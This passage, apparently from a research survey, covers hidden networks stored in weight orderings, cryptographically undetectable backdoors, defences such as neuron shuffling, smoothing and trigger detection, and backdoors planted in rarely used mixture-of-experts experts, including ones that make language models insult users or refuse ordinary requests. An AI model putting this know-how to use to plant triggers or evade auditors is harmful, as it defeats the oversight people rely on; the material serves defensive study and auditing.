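An inspector who knows nothing about the generator has to consider every order. Guo and colleagues define this as a decision problem called EXISTS-PERM. The inspector has a network h, labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of the suspected task, a loss function ℓ that measures the error on each example, and a threshold L. The problem is to decide whether there is a permutation π such that

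(1/n) × [ℓ(h_π(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h_π(xₙ), yₙ)] < L

where h_π is the network after the permutation. In other words, can any reordering of the weights do the suspected task well enough?

Guo and colleagues prove that EXISTS-PERM is NP-complete, one level below Wurm's trigger search. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed order by running the rearranged network on the examples.

The proof that the problem is hard translates a known NP-complete puzzle into it. The puzzle is a list of clauses with three terms each, and the aim is to set true/false variables so that exactly one term in every clause is true. The network in the proof is a single neuron with one weight per variable. A weight of +1 stands for true and −1 for false, so reordering the weights changes which variables are true.

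Each clause becomes a labelled example. The input is 1 for a variable that appears in the clause without "not", −1 for one that appears with "not", and 0 for the rest. The correct output is −1. Each true term adds 1 to the neuron's output and each false term subtracts 1, so one true term gives −1, while none, two or three give −3, 1 or 3. For example, if u is true, v is false and w is true, the clause "u or v or not w" has one true term (u), and the neuron computes 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The neuron therefore has zero error on all the examples exactly when the order of its weights solves the puzzle. Since reordering the weights cannot change how many are +1, the proof repeats the construction for every possible number of true variables.

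That proof covers networks that output a number. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues use a puzzle in which items must be arranged so that every given triple (a, b, c) appears in the order a-b-c, b-c-a or c-a-b. The weights are the numbers from 1 to n, so a permutation of the weights is an arrangement of the items. Each triple supplies three examples. The network gets the first right if a comes before b, the second if b comes before c, and the third if c comes before a. Permitted orders get two of the three right and other orders get only one, so an overall error rate of one third means the arrangement solves the puzzle.

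The theorems of Guo and colleagues imply that no polynomial-time method can solve EXISTS-PERM for every network and every set of examples unless P = NP, which remains an open question. This is narrower than their conclusion that detecting a hidden network is computationally infeasible. Like Wurm's theorem, these are worst-case results. The hard cases in the proofs are single neurons with artificial weights and data, so the theorems don't establish how hard detection is for a typical ResNet50 trained on photographs.

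The theorems also don't cover short keys. If the receiver's password is on a list of a million, the inspector can find it in minutes, even if EXISTS-PERM is hard.

### How well one network does both tasks

The ResNet50 experiments used four collections of small images: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Guo and colleagues trained networks on all six pairs of tasks, then on all four at once with a different key for each task. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five runs for some of these combinations.

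| Tasks in one network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 | 94.33 | 75.15 | – | – |
| SVHN and GTSRB | – | – | 97.74 | 97.33 |
| All four | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |

The largest drop among the six pairs was 0.45 percentage points. An inspector could not detect the secret network from a drop that small, because ordinary training choices can easily cause one as large.

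A network can hold more than four tasks. Guo and colleagues trained ten networks on the same task, using one set of weights in ten different orders, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points on CIFAR10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR100. Finding one secret network therefore doesn't rule out others. The smaller ResNet18 lost more accuracy than ResNet50, which suggests that secret networks use spare capacity and that larger models have room for more of them.

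### Clean networks can do secret tasks too

If the inspector finds an order of the weights in which a traffic-sign network does the suspected task well, that is weak evidence that somebody planted the task. Guo and colleagues took clean networks, each trained on one public task, and separately trained another network on a "secret" task. They then rearranged each clean network's weights to match the other network's as closely as possible. In effect, this puts the largest weight where the other network has its largest, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. If the available weights are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.7 and the desired ones are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, the best order is 0.7, 0.1, −0.4.

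| Secret task | Public task | Clean network, rearranged afterwards | Network with planted secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 90.60% | 92.84% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 91.46% | 93.09% |
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 89.51% | 92.48% |
| SVHN | CIFAR10 | 95.36% | 97.39% |
| SVHN | CIFAR100 | 93.02% | 97.45% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 93.45% | 96.95% |

For CIFAR10, a threshold of 92% accuracy would separate the clean networks from the planted ones, but by only about half a percentage point on each side. It would also miss a comparable network trained on all four tasks, which averaged 90.04% on CIFAR10, lower than the accuracy of two of the clean networks. A sender willing to accept 88% accuracy from the hidden network would also avoid detection. Matching finds only one good order for each clean network, and a better search might find orders with higher accuracy, narrowing or closing the gap.

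Research on training by rearrangement helps to explain these results. In *Train-by-Reconnect*, Qiu and Suda (2020) sorted the weights of each neuron in trained networks and found that the sorted lists were almost identical within a layer. Most of what a network has learned therefore seems to lie in the positions of its weights. They then trained classifiers from random weights by changing only their order. One small network reached about 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR10. Its weights had roughly 10^8,000,000 possible orders, but training took only about a hundred passes through the images because ordinary training steps were used to decide where each weight should go.

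*Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (Cai, Chen and Qiao, 2024) proves that a wide enough network with suitable random weights can approximate any continuous function of one variable if someone reorders its output weights, then shifts and rescales the result. Classifying images is far more complicated, but the theorem makes it less surprising that a clean network can take on an unrelated task.

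Good orders are thus common enough to find in clean networks, so EXISTS-PERM is a poor test for planted ones. A working key is much stronger evidence of planting, because a random order of a clean network is extremely unlikely to do anything useful. If a short key turns a traffic-sign classifier into a face recogniser, somebody almost certainly designed it that way.

### What the secret network needs in order to run

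The weights stay in their normal order until software rearranges them. That software must contain or receive the key, generate the permutation and move the weights, either while the model loads or later in memory. Guo and colleagues say that a manufacturer could also wire the permutation into a chip. In their hypothetical scenario, a company working with a spy agency sells models for phones, security cameras and cars, and an insider or a software update later activates the hidden networks. Shipping a separate spying network would be simpler, but the extra file size might attract attention.

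A customer who loads the weights with trusted software runs only the public network, so the auditor needs to check only that network and the loading software. Using trusted software is probably the best defence, but it depends on a competent review of that software. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) study a related technique that stores malicious programs, rather than a second network, in the order of a language model's weights. The code that recovers the program consists of ordinary array operations, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code would not flag it.

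The model file can also contain clues. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages recorded during training. A different order of weights produces different averages, so the file needs an extra set for each key, which would give an inspector good reason to be suspicious. The ResNet50 networks in the main experiments needed these extra sets. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with group normalisation, which calculates its averages afresh for each image and stores none. The network for CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 then scored 92.84% and 69.57%, against 93.35% and 68.22% for separate networks. A file without extra averages can therefore still contain a hidden network.

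The secret task also cannot have more output classes than the public one, so an inspector can rule out some secret tasks from the size of the final layer, at least for this version of the method.

### Finding and removing hidden networks

Researchers have since found other ways to hide one network inside another. *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023) disguises a secret network by keeping some of its filters (small groups of weights that detect visual patterns) and retraining the rest for an ordinary task. *Towards Deep Network Steganography* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds new filters to the secret network and trains only those for an ordinary task. The receiver uses a key to find and remove the added filters.

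Li, Li and colleagues tested whether two detectors could distinguish 100 of their disguised networks from 100 clean ones. The first, a classifier trained on histograms of the weights, was right on 21 of the 40 networks held back for testing (52.5%). The second, an existing backdoor detector, scored 50%, the same as guessing. Neither test was very demanding, because the training process was designed to keep the average and spread of the weights close to those of clean networks, and backdoor detectors are not designed to find a complete second network. But better tools may not exist yet. *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024) notes that almost all tools for detecting hidden content are designed for images, video and text.

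Detectors can also miss a conventional backdoor if they examine the network while the backdoor is dormant. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) presents backdoors that become active only after a small secret change to the weights. On digit classifiers, three detectors missed 90%, 86% and 72% of the dormant backdoors, although two of the three had caught every ordinary BadNets backdoor.

Removal looks more promising, because the user does not need to know whether anything is hidden. Neurons can be reordered without affecting the public task, so a user can shuffle them before running the model. The secret key then moves the weights from the wrong starting positions, and the resulting network should be as useless as one produced by a wrong key.

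Wood and Stringer tested this defence on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, after hiding data in its weights with several published techniques. Their shuffles moved every weight and destroyed the hidden data in every trial, whereas an earlier shuffling method had left data in the model's word table intact. Shuffling can slightly change the model's output, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The model's top choice for the next token stayed the same in about 98.7% of cases, compared with 97.6% after a mild form of 8-bit compression. Wood and Stringer did not try the defence on Guo and colleagues' networks, but it should work on them too, since they also depend on the exact position of each weight.

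Someone with a copy of the original network can undo the shuffle. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) compare each neuron's weights with those in the original to work out where the neuron was before the shuffle. In one example, they put every neuron in a layer back in place, even after some further training. This seems a minor threat here, because malicious software that carried the original network for comparison could just carry the secret network instead. Shuffling is therefore an easy precaution for anyone who uses weights from a stranger. It does not remove an ordinary backdoor from the public network, because shuffling leaves the function that network computes unchanged.

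## Planted backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even after a user shuffles the neurons, an auditor still has to check the public network for ordinary backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some kinds of network, no efficient test can find the backdoor if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. This is true even though the auditor has only one configuration to check and can inspect every weight.

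"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

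### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. One is the honest training algorithm. The other is a backdooring algorithm, which produces a model and a secret key. A test receives a model from one of the two and has to decide which. Its advantage is

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|

A test's advantage is the difference between the fraction of backdoored models it flags and the fraction of honest models it flags. A test that flags 30% of each has an advantage of zero, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. An efficient test runs in polynomial time in a security parameter n, which grows with the size of the problem. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. The backdoor is black-box undetectable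 if this holds for tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that also have the model's structure and all its weights.

Undetectability is a much stronger claim than the NP-completeness of the search for a hidden permutation. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a fast method could still catch 99% of the hidden networks people actually plant. Undetectability rules out such a method, because its probabilities are taken over the models that the backdooring algorithm produces.

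The proofs that no efficient test can find these backdoors assume that particular problems in cryptography are hard, because P ≠ NP alone is not known to be enough. The definition also describes what happens as n grows, so an auditor cannot use it to work out how large a network must be before the tests fail.

### Hiding from queries and hiding from inspection

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing triggered inputs does not help someone without the key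 make new ones, a property called non-replicability.

This backdoor is only black-box undetectable, because an auditor who reads the weights may notice the part that checks signatures. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to image classifiers, with the signature checker running as a separate block beside the classifier. A careful reviewer should find such a block, although most of the professionals in Langford's user study missed one.

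The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, but for a much narrower class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. This assumption can support a claim about typical models because, unusually, an efficient method for random instances of a related problem would also solve the hardest lattice instances.

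In this construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the client sees those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random one-layer ReLU networks. That proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of random data.

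If a training method has a white-box undetectable backdoor that lets small changes to the input fool the classifier, efficient verifiers cannot prove robustness to such changes for nearly all of the method's honest models, even if those models are robust. A verifier cannot prove that a backdoored classifier is robust, because it isn't. If the verifier could prove this for honest classifiers, running it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which contradicts undetectability. An auditor who rejected every network that the verifier could not clear would therefore reject almost everything the method produced.

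### Extending the proofs to deep networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to one hidden layer by redefining an honest model as one that a company trains in any way it likes and then obfuscates, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscation rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but reveals as little as possible about how it does so. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, every such pipeline has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

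Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by also assuming that a suitable way of hiding messages in text is available. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods for this form of obfuscation are far too slow for real networks. An auditor can also simply refuse obfuscated models.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a guarantee that holds even against tests with unlimited computing time. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

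- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m outputs.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

The key for this backdoor produces collisions, pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. A collision could cause a false match in a system that recognises images by comparing outputs. With unlimited time, an auditor could find collisions by exhaustive search, but networks of this kind without a backdoor also contain them, so finding one is not evidence that somebody planted a backdoor.

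Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test has an advantage greater than about √(m/n). They measure the strength of the backdoor by how much closer the key's collisions are than any that an efficient attacker could find without it. Under standard lattice assumptions, the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Suppose the first layer compresses 1,000,000 inputs into 10,000 outputs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best test has an advantage of about 0.1, so it guesses correctly about 55% of the time. The strength is about 10^25 divided by β. With a common setting of the activation function, each layer can increase β a hundredfold, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth.

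An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a quick test based on the overall size of the first-layer weights comes close to the limit. An auditor could combine these weak signals across many models from the same supplier.

Their demonstration used small pictures of clothing, and its first layer compressed 784 inputs into 256. For those numbers, the same rough formulas give an advantage of up to 0.57 and a strength below 1, so the theorem guarantees very little. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted solution was hundreds of millions of times better than the best that three search algorithms found. However, a backdoor that strong is statistically detectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests may still fail to find it, but they leave the question open.

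### Networks trained in the usual way

Most image classifiers have no fixed random layer, and training changes all their weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted backdoors in three ordinary designs: a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of honestly trained weights, so their proof compares the backdoored network with a substitute, a copy of the clean network with random noise added to some of its weights. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

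Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training would not naturally produce the noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a fair detector should pass the noisy copy because, under their assumptions, it gives the same answers as the clean network on almost all inputs. That seems right for a detector that judges only behaviour. But an auditor can also ask why a supplier added noise to the weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that the noise is hard to notice.

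The theorem is also weaker than the cryptographic definition because it shows that the advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast. The measured accuracies suggest that the networks in the experiments were not wide enough.

| Network and images | Noisy clean copy, accuracy | Backdoored, accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
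| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR10 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Vision Transformer, SVHN | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Vision Transformer, GTSRB | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test. The backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on average, so an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the backdoored version from the clean one. The small convolutional network lost 5 to 8 points. The Vision Transformer lost less than 1.5, so the claim that no efficient test can find the backdoor looks much more convincing for that design.

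Three existing detectors did poorly on these models, with a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. This is evidence about those three detectors, but the claim that no other efficient test can find the backdoors depends on the theorem.

Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer by changing only the final part of each network, strengthening a direction it already used to separate two classes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable to an auditor who has no clean model for comparison. They tried five defences, including pruning, added noise and two methods of reconstructing triggers, and none stopped the attack without making the model unusable.

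| Result | Networks covered | What the backdoor is hidden from | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Efficient tests that only send queries | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient tests with all the weights | Proof, if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if obfuscated after training | Efficient tests with all the weights | Proof, if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
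| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | All tests, apart from a small advantage | Proof |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Ordinary image classifiers | Efficient tests comparing it with a noisy clean copy | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary image classifiers | Efficient tests, with no clean model available | Conjecture and experiments |

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attacks that work through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard to learn,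 the attacker cannot plant it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When it depended on a rule that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The result helps an auditor only a little, because the defender needs correctly labelled triggered inputs, and someone inspecting a new model usually has none. It also does not apply to a supplier who edits a module's weights directly.

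### Is the key worth having?

Ordinary networks already have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. A hidden backdoor matters less if someone without the backdoor's key can do equal damage with these examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their white-box backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. For an input with d numbers, they estimate that natural examples need a change of about √d and the backdoor needs one of about d^ε for some small ε. If d is 1,000,000 and ε is 0.1, those changes are about 1,000 and 4. But Bogdanov and colleagues report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that in the lattice-based version an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it seems to add little to the danger the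 network already poses.

The signature backdoor has the opposite weakness. Its key gives the holder a power that nobody else can copy, but anyone who inspects the network can see the signature checker. Kalavasis and colleagues combine such a key with white-box undetectability, but their construction requires obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their key gives such a power in networks with a fixed random first layer, though the key produces collisions rather than a chosen wrong answer.

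The value of the key is less clear for ordinary classifiers. When Choudhary and colleagues applied their triggers to clean networks, the average success rate was below 3% in six of the nine combinations of network and dataset, so the planted weights make a difference. However, someone without the key might find another pattern that works, as Pham and Sun's program did in a clean digit classifier. Eggen and colleagues say that such channels exist in all trained networks and only have to be found, which suggests that anyone else with the weights could look for them.

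### Protection without detection

A defender can stop a backdoor from working without finding it. One way is to require a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant a backdoor. The client could supply these numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The approach also works less well for a client who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model than for one who is only renting computers.

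Further training is a less dependable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network as one of similar size that further training by gradient descent does not change. A customer might well suspect a network that never learns, but ordinary backdoors can also survive further training. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1% of the training data for 20 passes. The attack success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, but it stayed at 99% or more for two of the three networks on CIFAR10.

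In a third approach, called smoothing, the customer runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. In the loan example, the model might score many versions of an application, with loan amounts up to £1,000 above or below the real one. The last few digits of the real amount would have almost no effect on the average. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any model, even one built maliciously, as long as the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. The average also stays accurate if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input.

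An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input by more than the noise does, for example by £5,000. Adding more noise blocks that trigger but makes the model less accurate. Smoothing needs no access to the weights and works however many configurations the model has. It does not help if the trigger is the configuration itself, because adding noise to the input leaves the same modules running.

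*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Its methods use known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f is a linear function, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To avoid running the model on x, which may contain a trigger, the customer picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In the simplest setting, each input on its own is completely random, so the attacker cannot steer it towards a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process with new values of r makes errors rarer.

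The 2024 paper extends this idea to functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and to functions dominated by a few simple wave-like patterns. The customer has to know that the correct answers have this structure. That assumption may be reasonable for some scientific or financial predictions, but nobody knows a comparable formula for recognising faces or answering questions in English.

### Recognising a triggered input

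The remaining option is to watch for triggers while the model is in use. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2024) analyses this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, then changes the function's output on the trigger while keeping it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender then sees the changed function and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger.

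If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of its flexibility. For the defender to succeed with a more flexible class, the attacker's changes must affect a smaller share of inputs. With limited time, the defender can still succeed if the class is efficiently learnable. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh copy on them, and compares the two on the input being checked. The random inputs are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should give the original answer, and a disagreement suggests that the input triggers a backdoor.

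A defender does not always need to learn a copy. For small decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found an efficient defence even though nobody knows how to learn such trees efficiently in general. But if strong obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, and large neural networks can represent those functions. Kaneko notes that this impossibility result requires an attacker who can choose the function directly, which someone who can only poison data cannot do. The positive results assume a random trigger, whereas a real attacker can choose one that the defender's copy is likely to get wrong.

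## Mixture-of-experts models and their billions of expert selections

The router in a mixture-of-experts model picks a few experts for each token in each layer, so even a modest model has an enormous number of possible selections. An auditor could not check them all, but often does not need to, because the trained model is a single function that can be tested by giving it inputs. The number of selections matters when tests miss rarely used experts, or when someone changes how the model selects experts.

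### How the router chooses experts

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe a typical design in *DeepSeekMoE*. When a token reaches a layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, u. The router stores a list of the same length for each expert. It multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results, so an expert whose list resembles u gets a high score. It then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, keeps the K largest shares and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is

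u + g₁ × E₁(u) + g₂ × E₂(u) + … + g_N × E_N(u)

where N is the number of experts, E₁(u) is the output of expert 1 and g₁ is its share. All but K of the shares are zero, so the model only has to run K experts.

Suppose four experts have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If K is 2, the layer runs the first two experts and adds 0.64 times the first output and 0.24 times the second to u. The result passes to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. Some designs also include shared experts, which run for every token and so don't increase the number of combinations.

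### From 120 combinations to 10^212 paths

Dai and colleagues wanted many small experts instead of a few large ones, so that each could specialise more narrowly. A layer that runs 2 of 16 experts has C(16,2) = 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and running 8 of the resulting 64 takes the same amount of computation but allows C(64,8) = 4,426,165,368 combinations. A single layer of this kind therefore has slightly more combinations than the 32-switch model has configurations.

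The version of DeepSeekMoE with 16 billion parameters has 27 of these layers and runs 6 of 64 experts in each, besides the shared ones, according to Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* That gives C(64,6) = 74,974,368 combinations per layer. The choices in different layers multiply, so the number of paths that one token could take through the model is

74,974,368^27 ≈ 4 × 10^212

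Each token in a prompt takes its own path. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore has about 10^21,262 conceivable sequences of paths.

Newer models have more experts. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) includes measurements on a model with 397 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer. If 8 of the 512 ran for each token, a single layer would have about 1.1 × 10^17 combinations. The whole model would have too many paths to check one at a time on any hardware.

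### Possible paths and paths that occur

The router's weights stay fixed after training, so the input normally determines the whole path. An auditor can give the model a prompt and read the answer without knowing which experts ran. If no input leads to a path, a backdoor on that path can never affect the output.

Some paths are impossible. Suppose the first layer runs expert A when some number x is positive and expert B otherwise, and passes x on unchanged. The second layer runs expert C when x is above 1 and expert D otherwise. There are four conceivable paths, but B followed by C never occurs, because x cannot be both above 1 and at most 0.

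It is much harder to say how many paths are impossible in a real model. Counting the inputs does not settle it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^215 prompts of just 43 tokens, which is more than the number of paths through DeepSeekMoE. Dai and colleagues trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, so even if each token took a different path, training would cover only about one path in 10^200.

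The best available measurement comes from Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*. They used a model with 24 layers of 16 experts and recorded only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, which allows 16^24, or about 10^29, paths. Over about 7 million tokens of text, the entropy of the paths, a measure of their variety, was 22.2 bits, equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common paths. If every token had taken a different path, the entropy would have been about 22.7 bits.

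Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues emphasise that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths. For instance, they found that some paths mostly handle punctuation and others mostly handle people's names. But 7 million tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of 10^29 paths, and the entropy is close to the maximum for a sample of that size. A larger sample would almost certainly reveal many more paths, and the measurement gives no evidence that the total is small enough for an auditor to list.

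However, a model may not need so much variety. In another experiment, they identified the most common paths early in training and restricted the model, a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router, to those paths from then on. Its average score on eight language tests was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% with no restriction. A designer who wanted an auditable model could therefore limit it to a list of approved paths with little loss in test scores, at least at this scale (0.9 billion parameters). The list alone would not make exhaustive verification possible, because tokens influence each other as they pass through the model, and with 500 paths per token, a 100-token prompt still has about 10^270 possible sequences of paths.

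A single layer has far fewer combinations to check. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, runs 2 of 8 experts per layer, so each layer has 28 possible pairs. *CRISP* (2026) found that in 2,048 sequences of web text, the 7 most common pairs handled over 60% of the tokens and the 8 least common handled less than 10%. Running nearly every individual expert is even easier. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports measurements of a 35-billion-parameter model on 500,000 tokens each of encyclopedia text and code, in which at most one expert per layer never ran.

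### When the count matters

An auditor who tests the whole model learns only about the combinations of experts that the test inputs activate. If a combination runs for one token in a billion, a test of 10 million tokens has about a 1% chance of including it. Such a gap may be harmless if it is random, but an attacker can choose experts that the auditor's tests seldom use. A list of all the combinations would not help much, because the auditor would also need to find an input that activates each one.

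The kind of test text also affects which experts run. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the 64 experts used most for encyclopedia text and the 64 used most for code overlapped by only 16%, when chance alone would give 25%. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task-Agnostic*, found that combinations of experts also vary with the text, so two experts that often run together on code may rarely do so on mathematics. A large test in English prose may therefore miss many combinations that only programmers will use.

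Changing the selection rule after an audit changes the function the model computes. As its title suggests, *Training-Free Halving* concerns running half as many experts without retraining, which saves computation. If DeepSeekMoE ran 3 experts per layer instead of 6, each layer would have far fewer combinations (41,664), but the original audit would have covered none of them. Every layer's output would change, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests on the new version.

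Some compression methods change a model most where tests are least likely to detect the changes. *CRISP* proposes compressing rarely used combinations more heavily than common ones, because this has little effect on average accuracy. That is sensible engineering, but it makes average accuracy a poor check on how compression affected the rare combinations.

In some models, the path an input takes can depend on the other inputs processed at the same time. *BadPatches* (Te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) describes image classifiers in which each expert can process only a limited number of image pieces at once. When too many arrive, the model discards those with the lowest scores across the whole batch of images. An auditor who tests images one by one may therefore miss paths that occur when a busy service processes many together.

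### Backdoors planted in rarely used experts

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, planted backdoors in experts that the target task seldom uses, with triggers that lead the router to those experts. They attacked three open language models: Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and the smaller OLMoE. They used six tasks. Four were text classification (two on sentiment, one on topic and one on emotion). In the other two, the model writes a reply, and the backdoor makes it insult the user in one task and refuse an ordinary request in the other.

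The attack success rate was at least 97.8% in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task. In the other three, where the models classified emotions in tweets, it ranged from 61.6% to 92.6%. On clean inputs, each backdoored model's accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of the same model fine-tuned without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also tested the three models with the insult backdoor on 2,464 ordinary inputs each, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages. The insult appeared only once in all the models' responses to these inputs.

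Using rare experts helped the attack but was not essential. In four comparisons, backdoors in heavily used experts still succeeded 84.5% to 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues also altered two experts in OLMoE that the target task seldom used but that were the most used in their layer when the model summarised conversations. The summaries were as good as before, and the attack succeeded on 499 of 500 triggered inputs. An auditor who examined only experts that are rarely used overall would have missed this backdoor.

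On 200 triggered prompts, the backdoor succeeded 98% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, but it never succeeded when Wang and colleagues replaced the altered experts with clean copies. When they instead forced ordinary prompts through the altered experts, they got no planted responses in 200 attempts on any model. The backdoor needed both the trigger and the altered experts, so an auditor who made every expert run on ordinary text would have found nothing.

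Most of the defences Wang and colleagues tried were designed for models without experts, and these had little effect. The table gives their results for the insult backdoor in Mixtral. An automated judge scored the quality of replies to clean prompts from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Quality of clean replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.89 |
| Deleting odd words from the prompt | 96.0% | 5.08 |
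| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.5% | 5.96 |
| Pruning weights | 85.5% | 5.50 |
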